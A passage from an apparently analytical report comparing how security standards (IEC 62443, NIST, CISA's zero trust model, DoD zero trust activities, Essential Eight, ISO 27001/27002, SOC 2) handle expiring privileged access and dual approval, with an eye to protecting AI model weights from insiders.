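IEC 62443 is a family of security standards for industrial automation, such as the systems that run factories and power stations. Part 3-3 sets requirements for whole control systems. SR 2.1, as worded in The Art of Service's *IEC 62443 62443-3-3-FR2-SR-2-1*, requires the system to be able to enforce the authorizations of all human users, in support of segregation of duties and least privilege. SR 2.1 has four enhancements, which extend enforcement to software processes and devices, map permissions to roles, provide a supervisor override, and add dual approval.

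The dual approval enhancement covers actions that can seriously affect the industrial process. It applies only at security level 4, the highest of the standard's four levels. These levels are unrelated to RAND's SL1 to SL5.

IEC 62443 goes somewhat further than NIST. NIST's high baseline does not include dual authorization, so an organization that follows it gets dual authorization only by adding a control, whereas SR 2.1 includes dual approval at level 4. IEC 62443 also gives a criterion for choosing which actions need dual approval, serious impact on the process, while NIST leaves the choice to the organization. But Part 3-3 does not specify which level a plant should aim for, since CENELEC's *EN IEC 62443-3-3:2019* (2019), the European adoption of the standard, places the setting of target levels outside its scope. SR 2.1 also concerns what a system can do, so a plant can buy a system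 with a dual approval function and never turn it on.

Some suppliers don't offer dual approval. WinCC OA's *IEC 62443 FR*, a compliance table for an industrial control product, marks it as "Fail" under the matching requirement for components. CIP's *iec62443-4-2-FR-2*, which covers an open-source Linux platform for industrial use, also lists it as unsupported. These examples show that a supplier can meet much of the authorization requirement without dual approval, but two products are too few to establish what the industry does, and a plant could get the function from another component.

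Mappings between standards can hide this gap. MITRE's *Authorization Enforcement* (2020), part of a public catalog of attacks and defenses, lists SR 2.1 and AC-3 under the same defense. The match is reasonable for the base requirements, but meeting either one does not show that a company requires a second person for any action.

### Should dual authorization stay optional?

NIST's baselines have to suit thousands of very different systems, many of which hold nothing that would justify a second approver. Some organizations also lack the staff for one. NIST notes that municipalities and small businesses may be too small to provide everything it assumed in writing the baselines, and it lets a small organization substitute more frequent auditing, training or stronger personnel screening even for separation of duties. A town with one system administrator would be unable to act under a rule that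 requires two.

Dual authorization takes up staff time in larger organizations. If forty engineers each perform ten listed actions a week, and each approval takes a colleague five minutes, approvals take about 33 hours a week, most of a full-time job. People who approve that many requests will probably stop reading them. Waiting for approval can also make security worse. An engineer who sees weights leaving the cluster at three in the morning should be able to cut the connection without waking a colleague.

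These are good reasons to keep AC-3(2) out of a general baseline, but much weaker reasons for a frontier AI developer to do without it. Such a developer has enough staff, and it faces the insider threats that AC-3(2) is meant to address and that the baselines expressly leave out. The substitutes for a small organization mostly deter theft or reveal it afterwards, and a developer cannot recall stolen weights.

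Because AC-3(2) leaves the list of covered actions blank, the developer can also limit the time spent on approvals. If the list is short enough that each engineer needs one approval a week, the 33 hours fall to a little over three. The objection about emergencies is much weaker if the developer requires two people for actions that expose the weights or weaken their protection, and only one for actions that cut off access. Stopping a copy can be urgent, but it is hard to think of an emergency in which one person must start one immediately and alone.

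Organizations also routinely add controls to baselines. The U.S. Department of Education added AC-5 to its baseline for low-impact systems, where NIST does not require it. A developer could likewise adopt AC-3(2) for its weight storage without applying it to the rest of the company.

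## Expiring access in CISA's maturity model and the federal zero trust mandate

NIST's baselines let an organization decide whether its administrators' privileges expire. US zero trust policy comes closer to recommending expiry, but mainly in guidance that agencies don't have to follow. CISA's *Zero Trust Maturity Model* (2023) places permanent access at the lowest of four stages and just-in-time access at the highest. The binding White House order, Memorandum M-22-09, sets no time limit on privileged access in its identity section.

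The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) leads the defense of civilian federal agencies' systems. Its model divides zero trust into five pillars (identity, devices, networks, applications and workloads, and data) and describes the functions in each pillar at four stages (Traditional, Initial, Advanced and Optimal). Version 2.0, released in April 2023, added a function called access management to the identity pillar.

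### The four stages of access management

At the Traditional stage, an agency grants permanent access to both privileged and ordinary accounts and reviews it periodically. A company that gives an engineer permanent administrator rights and reviews them yearly is at this stage, even if it meets NIST's high baseline.

At the Initial stage, all access expires, including privileged access, and the review is automated. CISA sets no maximum period. If the company chooses 30 days, the engineer keeps her rights for 720 hours to do a two-hour job. CISA also does not specify what the automated review must check or whether it may renew the access. A script could arguably fit the wording by confirming every 30 days that she still works on the storage team and then renewing her rights. She would effectively have standing privilege, although the script would remove her rights within a month of her leaving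 the team.

At the Advanced stage, agencies grant access based on need and for a single session, and limit it to particular actions and resources. An engineer who needed to reconfigure a storage service would request the rights to do so, use them for one session and lose them when it ended. CISA doesn't specify how long a session may last.

At the Optimal stage, the agency uses automation to authorize just-in-time and just-enough access for individual actions and resources. The engineer might get the right to restart one service on one cluster for twenty minutes, and need a new grant to change its settings. Most of the reduction in hours of access comes at the Advanced stage, even though the term "just-in-time" appears in this function only at the Optimal stage. The Optimal stage mainly adds narrower grants and automated decisions.

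These descriptions are short enough that agencies can interpret them differently. In an early interpretation, the *Zero Trust Maturity Model, Version 2* (2023) from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) places role-based access control, in which people receive permissions through a role or group, at the Traditional or Initial stage. Under that interpretation, adding the engineer to the administrator group for two hours would not bring the company to the Advanced stage, because she would still have the group's broad rights during that time. CISA's description of the function does not mention roles, so another agency might score the same arrangement higher.

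CMS's *Zero Trust Maturity Identity Pillar*, part of its technical reference architecture for 2026, matches three existing CMS rules to access management. Their titles suggest that the rules require a valid purpose for access, have business owners administer privileges, and make one office responsible for certain users' identities. None of the titles mentions expiry. CMS says the list is not comprehensive, so other rules may set time limits, but the list itself is not evidence that anyone's access expires.

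### Administrator rights and access to data

Each pillar can progress at its own pace, which matters for model weights because the weight files are data. In the data pillar, CISA first mentions time limits at the Advanced stage, and only "where applicable". Just-in-time data access comes at the Optimal stage. A company at the Initial stage in both the identity and data pillars could therefore make the engineer's administrator rights expire while giving her a permanent right to read the weights. Anyone assessing the company should ask for its stage in both pillars.

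In the applications pillar, an agency at the Optimal stage goes beyond time limits by removing administrators' access to deployment environments and letting automated processes deploy code. If the engineer could make every routine change by editing a configuration file that software then applied, she would not need an administrator session. Someone would still need access when the automation failed, and whoever controlled the automation would hold very powerful access.

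### Reaching the top stage without a second person

CISA's maturity model does not mention a second human approver at any stage. It comes closest in the applications pillar, where the Advanced stage has separate teams for development, security and operations, which is separation of duties rather than dual authorization.

The higher stages of CISA's maturity model tend to take people out of the process. At the Initial and Advanced stages, an agency still manages privileged users' identities by hand, including adding, removing and disabling them. At the Optimal stage, it automates this for all users. A manual step gives a person a chance to notice a strange new account, but it isn't a second approval, since one administrator could perform it alone.

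An organization could reach the top stage of CISA's maturity model with fully automated access grants that no second person approves. Suppose an engineer asks to copy a weight file to a test cluster. Software confirms that she has an open ticket, a phishing-resistant login, a healthy laptop and a low risk score, then gives her fifteen minutes to make that one copy. This access is automated, just-in-time and just-enough.

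Two features of the Optimal stage reduce this danger. Continuous checks on identity and risk would hinder a thief using her account, and a narrow grant would limit her to the approved copy. But a narrow grant doesn't protect the weights if the approved copy is itself the theft. Risk analysis flags unusual behavior, so it may miss an insider whose job regularly involves copying weights.

A company that also requires a colleague's approval can probably still reach Optimal, the top stage, if software waits for the approval, then issues the grant and revokes it on time. A strict assessor might disagree, because CISA's general criteria for Optimal include "fully automated" lifecycles and a human decision could count as a leftover manual step. But CISA describes the model as a general guide rather than a strict set of requirements, and the strict reading would have the odd result of lowering a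 company's rating for adding protection against insiders. Even on the more lenient reading, the company gets no extra credit for the approver.

### What M-22-09 requires

*Moving the U.S. Government Toward Zero Trust Cybersecurity Principles* (Young, 2022), or memorandum M-22-09, gave executive departments and agencies 60 days to submit implementation plans and until the end of fiscal year 2024, September 30, 2024, to meet specific security goals. Shalanda Young issued it as acting director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management.

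The memorandum groups its goals under CISA's five pillars but does not require agencies to reach any of CISA's stages. It could not have required the access management function, because CISA added that function fifteen months later. OMB's *Federal Zero Trust Strategy* (2022) aims for a shared baseline of "early zero trust maturity", far short of the Optimal stage.

The identity section mixes binding instructions, which use the word "must", with advice, which uses "should".

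| Subject in the identity section | Force | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Centralized identity management for agency users | Must | End of fiscal year 2024 |
| Phishing-resistant multifactor authentication for staff, contractors and partners | Must | End of fiscal year 2024 |
| At least one signal about the user's device in authorization decisions | Must in the list of actions; "should work to" in the explanation | End of fiscal year 2024 |
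| An end to compulsory special characters and regular password changes | Must | January 2023 |
| Evaluation of every access request, with the ability to re-evaluate active sessions | Should | None |
| Permissions more granular and dynamic than fixed roles | Should | None |
| Expiry of privileged access | No provision | None |
| Approval by a second person | No provision | None |

The section's one passage on privileged access management covers tools that give an administrator a short-lived credential that works as a single factor. Young warns agencies not to use such tools as a general substitute for multifactor authentication or to put off modernizing old systems, but calls them an important tool for highly privileged systems that are hard to modernize. She objects to relying on a single factor, not to short-lived credentials. The passage doesn't require any agency to issue them.

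Microsoft's *Meet authorization requirements of memorandum 22-09* lists privileged access management (PAM) controls among the memorandum's requirements. This overstates what the memorandum's identity section requires. A company may have good reasons to buy PAM software, but that section does not oblige it to make administrators' access expire.

A federal agency could let the engineer keep her administrator rights permanently and still meet the binding identity actions, as long as she logged in through its central identity system with a smart card and used a laptop that the system recognized.

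### A duty to report the stage

A later memorandum made CISA's voluntary stages part of agencies' reporting. The White House's *FY26 Cybersecurity Priorities Memo* (2024), M-24-14, told agencies to show in their budget requests how they were increasing their maturity across CISA's pillars, and to submit updated zero trust plans within 120 days with their current and target maturity. The trade publication MeriTalk dated the memorandum July 10, 2024, which put the deadline in early November. MeriTalk expected about 100 agencies to submit updates, though perhaps not publicly.

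Agencies had to report their current stage and a target stage. An agency that truthfully reported permanent administrator access, with the Initial stage as its target, would have met the reporting requirement on this point. Budget officials could press the agency to aim higher, so the stages had some influence, but CISA's description of just-in-time access did not become a rule.

M-22-09 appears to remain in force in late 2026, although OMB has withdrawn other cybersecurity memoranda from the Biden administration. In January 2026, it rescinded M-22-18 and M-23-16, which required agencies to collect statements from suppliers about how they developed their software (Mayer Brown, *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda*, 2026). It later replaced its 2021 logging rules with a more selective approach, according to FedScoop's *OMB swaps Biden-era cyber memo for new prioritized logging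 tactic*. Neither change withdrew M-22-09, and in November 2026 Congress's auditors and a CISA official were still measuring agencies against OMB's zero trust policy. M-22-09 has no apparent successor, so its 2024 deadline has passed without a general replacement.

### What agencies have achieved

The most detailed recent evidence covers planning and comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2026) compared the zero trust plans of 22 large civilian agencies with selected guidance from OMB and NIST. By August 2026, five agencies had fully addressed that guidance and 17 had not. GAO made 40 recommendations to those 17 agencies. Several of them cited limited staff and money.

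FedScoop's *Just 5 agencies have fully adopted federal zero-trust measures, GAO finds* reports that 20 of the 22 agencies had fully developed a zero trust plan. NASA had partly developed one, and the Department of Health and Human Services was instead tracking progress across its component agencies. But some plans had gaps in what they covered. Thirteen agencies had documented the maturity of all their high-value assets and high-impact systems, six had done so partly, and three had not done so, so leaders at nine agencies lacked a full record of where their most important systems stood in CISA's maturity model.

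GAO also told several departments, including Agriculture, Education and Energy, to fully identify the people and other entities (“actors” in NIST's terms) that use their systems. An agency needs to know who all its administrators are before it can make all their access expire.

CISA gives a more favorable account. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Official* (2026), Greg Bird, a deputy associate director at CISA, said that by September 2026, 90 percent of the large agencies and about 87 percent of the rest of the government had begun implementing zero trust and were well on their way to an optimal level of deployment. His account and GAO's can both be true, since an agency can install many tools while its plan remains incomplete. But an agency counts as having begun long before it makes any administrator's access expire, and neither account shows how many administrators still hold permanent privileges.

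Bird also urged agencies to "stop proving that controls exist and start proving that they actually work". To test expiring access, an agency could give the engineer a two-hour grant, leave her session open, and have her try a harmless privileged command ten minutes after the grant should have ended. Published results would be far better evidence than the number of agencies with a plan.

### Australia's Essential Eight

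The Australian Signals Directorate, a signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, publishes the Essential Eight, a set of eight basic protections with its own maturity levels. One is restricting administrative privileges. In the November 2023 edition, an organization at level one checks requests for privileged access when people first submit them. At level two, it disables privileged access after 12 months unless someone revalidates it, and after 45 days without use. Just-in-time administration appears only at level three, the highest.

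Since July 2022, Australia's Protective Security Policy Framework has required level two from non-corporate Commonwealth entities, broadly the departments and agencies that are legally part of the national government. Just-in-time administration is a level three requirement, so this obligation does not cover it. A private AI developer would have to meet level two only if a contract or another rule required it.

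Even so, level two sets a maximum period after which privileged access ends by default, which CISA's Initial stage and the identity section of M-22-09 do not. That period is twelve months, which is very long for the engineer's purposes, and because she uses her rights every week, the 45-day inactivity rule never applies to her. Level three would limit her access to the time she needs, but it does not require a second person to approve the grant. If a developer claims to follow the Essential Eight, its customers should ask which level it has reached, because at level two the engineer could keep her administrator rights for a year at a time.

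## Just-in-time administration in the Defense Department's zero trust activities

The US Defense Department (DoD), which also uses the name Department of War, has an explicit goal of removing permanent administrator privileges. This goes beyond M-22-09, whose identity section doesn't limit how long privileged access may last. The department has given its organizations until September 30, 2027, the end of fiscal year 2027, to finish the first part of its zero trust work. But its wording is inconsistent about whether, by that date, administrators' access must be set to expire or must only run through a central tool.

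DoD (2022) divided zero trust into 45 capabilities and broke these down into 152 activities, each at either the Target or Advanced level. Every organization in the department must complete the Target activities, but only some must also complete the Advanced ones, depending on how sensitive their systems and information are. SC Media's *Updated Pentagon zero trust strategy release imminent* lists 91 Target outcomes due by fiscal 2027 and 61 Advanced outcomes due by fiscal 2032.

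MeriTalk's *DISA Prepares New ICAM, Thunderdome Procurement Opportunities* describes a wider duty for all of the department's components and their supporting contractors to reach both levels. However, DoD's *Roadmap Updates*, the revised list of activities, defines components as the military departments, defense agencies and combatant commands, among others, but not contractors. An AI developer that works for the department should therefore check its contract for any such duty. Other developers can use the activities only as a benchmark.

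### Capability 1.4 and its four activities

Capability 1.4 covers privileged access management (PAM). DoD describes its focus as the "removal of permanent administrator/elevated privileges". A component first installs a PAM system and moves its privileged users onto it. Later, it automates approval of their requests and uses analysis of their behavior to inform those decisions.

| Activity | Level | Outcomes |
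|---|---|---|
| 1.4.1 Implement system and migrate privileged users, part 1 | Target | The component has a PAM tool and knows which applications and devices support such tools. Applications that do so use PAM to control emergency and built-in accounts. |
| 1.4.2 Implement system and migrate privileged users, part 2 | Target | Privileged activities have moved to PAM, and access is fully managed. |
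| 1.4.3 Real-time approvals and JIT/JEA analytics, part 1 | Advanced | The component has identified the accounts, applications and data that pose the greatest risk to the department's mission. Access to applications and services through PAM tools follows the JIT/JEA method. Requests for privileged access are automated as appropriate. |
| 1.4.4 Real-time approvals and JIT/JEA analytics, part 2 | Advanced | Software that analyzes behavior feeds into the PAM tool's approval of JIT/JEA accounts. |

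In Activity 1.4.1, the component starts with the applications that are easy to connect to the PAM tool. In 1.4.2, it connects the harder ones. It handles exceptions according to risk and aims to move off or shut down any application that cannot work with the tool.

None of the outcomes for 1.4.1 and 1.4.2 mentions expiry. If the engineer's cluster belonged to a defense component, after 1.4.2 she would reach it through the PAM tool, which might keep the administrator password in a vault and record her sessions. But the tool could still let her retrieve the password at any hour without new approval, so she would have standing privilege even though her access was managed and logged.

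The department evidently wants more than that. The description of activity 1.4.1 contrasts PAM with "static and direct privileged permissions". Under activity 1.7.1, also at Target level, components remove static privileged users or reduce their permissions where possible, but DoD presents this as preparation for dynamic access. The activity's outcomes require a component to audit its privileged users and remove unnecessary access. As with NIST's periodic reviews, an engineer who uses her rights every week would probably keep them.

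### What is due by September 2027

Activity 1.2.2, rule-based dynamic access, is at Target level and mentions JIT access. Components build rules that enable and disable privileges dynamically, and use the PAM tool to move privileged accounts to JIT and JEA. One of the two outcomes is "All possible applications use JIT/JEA permissions for administrative users." Activity 1.4.3 has a very similar outcome at Advanced level. If all possible applications already use JIT/JEA for administrators by 2027, much of the work scheduled for 2032 under 1.4.3 seems to repeat 1.2.2.

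On a lenient reading, a component needs only a working PAM system by September 2027 and can leave JIT access until 1.4.3. The description of capability 1.4 partly supports this reading because it places the PAM system before the automation. DoD also names only two predecessors for 1.2.2, the user inventory and single authentication, so a planner working from that list might not expect 1.2.2 to depend on a PAM tool.

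On a strict reading, administrators' access must be just-in-time by September 2027 in every application where this is possible. This reading is more convincing, mainly because DoD assesses each activity separately when judging whether an organization has reached a level. A component that has not achieved the outcomes of activity 1.2.2 has not completed the Target activities, regardless of what activity 1.4.3 contains.

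The JIT outcome in 1.2.2 is also unlikely to be a mistake, because DoD kept the same wording from an earlier revision of the list. In the later revision, DoD updated only the Target activities, so 1.4.3 has not yet been updated, and the overlap may be left over from older text.

The list of predecessors is weak evidence for the lenient reading because it is incomplete. According to its description, activity 1.2.2 uses rules from the periodic authentication activity, which is also missing from the list.

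The two activities also need not duplicate each other. Activity 1.2.2 can make administrators' rights temporary while a person still approves each request, and 1.4.3 can then automate those decisions. Activity 1.4.3 might also extend the method beyond administrators, since its outcome refers to access in general.

The department's own time estimates are compatible with the strict reading. DoD gives each activity a notional duration, apparently in months:

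- 1.4.1: 12.4
- 1.4.2: 14.4
- 1.2.2: 22.1

If a component did these one after another, they would take 48.9 months, which fits into the 60 months of fiscal years 2023 to 2027. A component that started 1.4.1 only in December 2026 would finish 1.4.2 in early 2029, well after the deadline. These estimates are rough, because DoD got its original durations by having three teams judge the effort each activity would take. DoD treats the dates of individual activities as recommendations and only the final deadline as mandatory.

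Even the strict reading gives components a lot of discretion, because the activity does not define "possible". If a hypothetical component ran 200 applications and its PAM tool could grant temporary rights in 120 of them, the administrators of the other 80 could keep permanent rights after the deadline. The component should be able to name most of those 80, because 1.4.1 requires it to identify the applications that do not support PAM tools. An assessor should ask for that list and the reason each application is on it.

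The activity doesn't set a maximum length for a JIT grant either, so anyone relying on a component's claim to have reached Target level should ask how long its grants typically last.

### Automated approvals in activity 1.4.3

In the description of 1.4.3, components move privileged access requests into the PAM tool "for automated approvals and denials", so the phrase "real-time approvals" does not necessarily mean that somebody looks at each request.

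The PAM tool could look up the engineer's attributes, such as the groups she belongs to, compare them with its rules, and grant or refuse her request within seconds. No colleague needs to see the request, which is also true at CISA's Optimal stage.

Activity 1.4.4 adds a behavior check to the PAM tool, using software that models how each user normally works and detects departures from that pattern, so an unusual request might fail. Activities 1.6.2 and 1.6.3, also at the Advanced level, connect the same kind of software to JIT decisions, first for critical services and later for all monitored ones.

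This kind of check misses insiders whose normal work involves copying weights, and it also produces false alarms. To use invented numbers, suppose a component handles 100,000 privileged requests a year and one is malicious. If the software flags 90 percent of malicious requests and 1 percent of legitimate ones, it will flag about 1,000 legitimate requests a year, and a flagged request will have roughly a 1 in 1,100 chance of being malicious. The component could refuse every flagged request, which would block a lot of legitimate work, or send them to a person, who would have about 19 to review each week.

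None of the activities in the department's User pillar requires a second person to approve a privileged request. The closest is activity 1.8.3, at the Advanced level, in which a change of privileges triggers further authentication, such as a prompt on the user's phone. This helps confirm the user's identity but doesn't involve a second person.

Automation could even remove a second person who already reviews requests. If a manager currently reads every request, a component could replace the manager with rules and count this as progress on activity 1.4.3. The engineer's access would still expire after two hours, but nobody would have a chance to ask why she needed to copy the weights.

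The department only requires components to automate requests "as appropriate", so they can keep a human approver for dangerous ones. Under Activity 1.4.3, components also identify the accounts, applications and data that pose the greatest risk to the mission, and requiring a human approver for these would be sensible.

There is a reasonable case for automating as much of the rest as possible. In *DISA boss highlights need for training, standardization to prepare for new era* (Harper, 2026), Lt. Gen. Paul Stanton, head of the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), argues that the department cannot keep pace with attackers who use AI unless it automates configuration changes and uses AI agents in its defense. His argument would extend to administrators who need access during a fast-moving attack, although he was not discussing access requests. It would not extend to people who want to copy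 sensitive data.

### What the Zero Trust Overlays add

The activity list describes each result in a sentence or two, which gives an assessor little to test. For each capability, DoD's *Zero Trust Overlays* (2024) map NIST controls to the activities and their outcomes, and add guidance on implementing the controls.

Many of these controls are already in the baselines, but DoD considers the baselines too generic for zero trust and uses the guidance to add the missing context. An activity may need only part of a control, so components do not always have to implement all of it. They therefore cannot determine what is required from a control's number in the overlays alone.

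The relevant entries for administrators' access are AC-2(6), dynamic privilege management, and AC-3(2), dual authorization. An assessor should look for both in the User pillar's tables for capabilities 1.2 and 1.4, because the short activity descriptions are not enough to determine which enhancements apply.

NIST's AC-2(6) fits activity 1.2.2 well because the activity's description of enabling and disabling privileges dynamically is close to the control's. The component would still have to write the expiry rule itself.

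AC-3(2) has no counterpart in the four activities of capability 1.4. If the control does not apply, a component can complete all four activities without involving a second approver, though the component may still choose to add it.

The overlays date from February 2024 and build on the department's 2022 roadmap, but the revised activity list appears to date from 2025. The revision clarified the intended end state of each Target activity, so a component should check that the overlays' guidance still fits the activity's current wording.

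### NSA's guidelines and the next strategy

Guidance published in 2026 supports the strict reading of the 2027 deadline. NSA's *Zero Trust Implementation Guideline Primer* (2026) sorts the 152 activities into five phases. Discovery, Phase One and Phase Two cover the Target level, and Phases Three and Four cover the Advanced level. According to ExecutiveGov, Phase One has 36 activities and supports capabilities including privileged access management, and Phase Two has 41 activities. NSA places activity 1.2.2 in Phase Two. A component that follows this order would therefore move its administrators to JIT access before starting any Advanced activity.

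NSA (2026) released the guidelines for Phases One and Two on January 30. When NSA (2026) launched a website for the series on May 28, it promised to add future phases but had published nothing beyond Phase Two. Components planning the automated approvals in activity 1.4.3 therefore still had no NSA guideline for that activity.

NSA describes the recommendations in these guidelines as neither prescriptive nor mandatory. The department itself imposes the 2027 deadline. National security systems are a partial exception, because DoD acknowledges that the director of NSA, as national manager for those systems, sets their zero trust guidance. NSA could presumably use that role to require JIT access, but it has not done so in these guidelines.

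In December 2025 Randy Resnick, senior adviser to the department's zero trust office, expected to publish version 2.0 of its zero trust strategy around March 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon plans to publish zero trust strategy 2.0 in early 2026* (2025). The new version would extend zero trust to weapons, industrial equipment and other systems beyond ordinary IT. The department does not appear to have published it by early December 2026. Harper reported in late November that the Target deadline was still the end of fiscal 2027.

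The next revision of the activity list could matter more for administrators' access because DoD plans to update the Advanced activities. DoD could use that update to remove the overlap between activities 1.2.2 and 1.4.3 and to specify when a person must approve a request.

### Progress toward the deadline

The department has about ten months left. The public evidence shows a lot of activity, but it is thin on privileged access.

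MeriTalk quotes Greg Bird, the CISA official who reported on civilian agencies' progress, as saying that 20 of 24 major IT programs at the department had begun adopting zero trust as of 2025. As with his civilian figures, a program can count as having begun without time-limiting any administrator's access. GAO's November 2026 audit covered only civilian agencies, so it is not an independent check on the department.

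The most encouraging result is that Thunderdome, DISA's zero trust system, passed 152 zero trust exercises in tests in April 2025, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Inside the Pentagon’s 2025 Cyber, Tech, Acquisition Reforms*. This is good evidence that the department has a design that works under test, but much weaker evidence about the thousands of applications that components already run, many of which predate the design.

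Those applications seem to be the main obstacle. Brian Hermann, who runs DISA's cyber acquisitions, told reporters in June 2026 that they had modernized at different rates and had not uniformly adopted the department's approved identity systems, according to MeriTalk. This affects JIT access because a central tool can't easily remove an administrator's rights in an application that keeps its own list of administrators.

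The central tools are also fragmented. In MeriTalk's *Pentagon Seeks to Modernize IT Beyond Network Consolidation*, Ryan McArthur, an official in the chief information officer's office, says the department and the military services run multiple identity and PAM systems that they need to consolidate. He wants to simplify first, because "I can't automate chaos." This suggests that the automated approvals of 1.4.3 are some way off. In *DISA shops for modernized identity prototype to support shift to zero-trust security*, Mitchell (2026) reported in November that DISA was still looking for a company to prototype an enterprise identity system, which the agency calls the critical first layer of its zero trust architecture.

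The Coast Guard is behind schedule and has 300 applications to move to modern identity management, according to ExecutiveGov's *Coast Guard Task Force Takes On Zero Trust at Scale*. It recently modernized one application in three weeks, though it had expected the work to take one to two years. At three weeks each, 300 applications would take 900 weeks of work, so about 18 teams would have to work in parallel to finish in the roughly 50 weeks between October 2026 and the deadline. The Coast Guard may need fewer teams if it retires or merges some of the applications. Moving an application to modern identity management makes it easier to give its administrators temporary rights, but someone still has to remove their permanent ones.

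A component that reaches Target level may not stay there. In *US Air Force cloud breach underscores risks ahead of 2027 zero trust*, Bernstein (2026) writes that after the reported breach of Cloud One, the Air Force's cloud platform, experts described zero trust as a moving target rather than an end state. For example, a component could move every administrator to JIT access in September 2027 and then add a permanent account for a new application the following month.

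The department could better measure its progress on just-in-time administration with information it already expects components to collect. Defense One's *Pentagon preps for end-of-year, zero trust blitz* (2025) reported that in September 2025 the department was preparing to review dozens of detailed action plans from its organizations, but these plans describe intended future access. Under activity 1.1.1, each component must also identify its privileged users. If the department published the share of those users whose rights expire by default, and the usual length of a grant, outsiders could see whether activity 1.2.2 had removed standing privilege.

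## Privileged access in ISO 27001, SOC 2, CIS Controls and PCI DSS

Few private AI developers have to follow the Defense Department's activities, but many have customers who want evidence that they meet a commercial standard. Four common ones are ISO/IEC 27001, SOC 2, the CIS Controls and the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). A company could give an engineer permanent administrator rights and still satisfy all four. PCI DSS requires companies to disable some accounts between uses, but mainly those of outside suppliers.

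### Who assesses what

| Standard | Result | Who assesses | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27001:2022 | A certificate, normally valid for three years with yearly surveillance audits | An outside certification body | A management system whose boundary the company draws |
| SOC 2 | A report containing an auditor's opinion | An independent accounting firm | A system that the company describes |
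| CIS Controls v8.1 | Usually a self-assessment | The company, or a consultant it hires | Whatever the company includes |
| PCI DSS v4.0.1 | A compliance report or a self-assessment questionnaire | A qualified assessor or, often for smaller merchants, the company itself | Systems that handle payment card data or could affect its security |

These standards are binding mainly through contracts. Card companies and banks require merchants to meet PCI DSS, and large customers often require an ISO 27001 certificate or a SOC 2 report.

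An assessment may not cover every system that holds model weights. A PCI DSS assessor would normally have no reason to look at a cluster that holds only weights. A SOC 2 examination generally covers a system that provides a service, according to *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022), an appendix to a written statement by Blanco and Best on cybersecurity in health benefit plans. For an AI developer, that system might be the servers that answer customers' requests, so a research cluster holding the same weights could fall outside the report.

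A company that relies on another firm's services may also leave that firm's controls out of its SOC 2 description. Auditors call this the carve-out method. If the developer rents its cluster from a cloud provider and uses this method, the report won't cover the provider's administrators, who may be able to reach the same machines.

### One sentence in ISO/IEC 27001

The standard comes from a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The 2022 edition, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2022), sets requirements for an organization's process for assessing risks, choosing safeguards and checking that they work. Annex A lists 93 controls, and control 8.2 covers privileged access in one sentence:

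"The allocation and use of privileged access rights shall be restricted and managed."

The control sets no time limit, review frequency or number of approvers. Control 5.18 requires the organization to grant, review, change and remove access rights according to its own policy, and control 5.3 requires it to separate conflicting duties. A 2024 amendment about climate change did not change any of the three controls.

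An organization may also exclude controls in Annex A, but it cannot claim conformity if it leaves out any requirement in clauses 4 to 10, which cover matters such as risk assessment and internal audit. The organization first decides which controls it needs to address its risks, then compares them with Annex A to make sure it hasn't overlooked any. In a Statement of Applicability, it records which controls are necessary, why it included them, whether it has implemented them, and why it excluded any control in the annex.

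An AI developer plainly has administrators, so it would struggle to justify excluding 8.2. Including the control and implementing it loosely is much easier. The Statement can also list a control as necessary but not yet implemented, so readers should check whether 8.2 is listed as implemented.

### The advice in ISO/IEC 27002

The companion standard, ISO/IEC 27002, gives guidance on each control. India adopted it without changes as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Security, Cybersecurity and Privacy Protection* (2022). It repeats the sentence in 8.2 with "should" in place of "shall", and then lists points that an organization should consider. They include:

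- deciding who can approve privileged rights, and withholding the rights until the approval process is complete;
- setting requirements for when privileged rights expire;
- granting temporary access for only the time window that an approved change or activity needs, instead of granting it permanently;
- reviewing privileged users regularly and after any organizational change;
- logging all privileged access;
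- keeping administrator identities separate from those used for email and web browsing.

The advice on time windows describes just-in-time access without using that term. The 2013 edition had no explicit counterpart, according to ISMS.online, which sells compliance software. ISO/IEC 27002 says people often call this arrangement a break-glass procedure, a term that usually refers to emergency access in other documents. A company that mentions its "break-glass procedure" in an ISO audit may therefore mean the ordinary way its engineers get administrator rights.

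Another item recommends allocating privileged rights "as needed and on an event-by-event basis". Read literally, this would require a new grant for every job. But the explanation that follows only limits rights to competent people and to the minimum their roles require. It does not specify how long the rights should last, and neither does NIST's discussion of AC-6.

A company can be certified to ISO/IEC 27001 without following the advice in ISO/IEC 27002. ISO/IEC 27001 formally incorporates only the vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC 27000, and lists ISO/IEC 27002 in its bibliography. An auditor therefore has little basis for failing a company merely because its administrators' rights don't expire.

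The company's own risk assessment could give the auditor a better basis. Suppose the developer rates the theft of weights by an administrator as likely and very damaging, and concludes it needs expiring access to reduce the risk. ISO/IEC 27001 then requires it to carry out that plan, and an auditor who found administrators with permanent access could record a nonconformity. The developer could instead conclude that logging and periodic reviews are enough. The people responsible for the risk would then have to accept the remaining risk, and the auditor could question their reasoning but could not choose the control for them.

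### SOC 2 and the company's description of itself

In a SOC 2 examination, an accounting firm evaluates a company's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). The CC6 series of criteria covers logical and physical access. CC6.1 deals with protecting information through access controls, and CC6.2 deals with registering and authorizing users before issuing credentials.

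CC6.3 is the criterion most relevant to standing privilege. As reproduced in Cloudaware's *CC6.3-4 Reviews Access Roles and Rules*, it has the company authorize, modify or remove access based on roles, responsibilities, or the system's design and changes, while giving "consideration" to least privilege and segregation of duties. A company can meet this criterion and still give permanent rights to an engineer whose role is to administer storage.

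Each criterion comes with points of focus, which are examples of what a company might do to meet it. One under CC6.3 describes periodic reviews to find people and system accounts with unnecessary access. But the AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020) does not require anyone to assess whether a company addresses each point, and management may adapt the points or use others.

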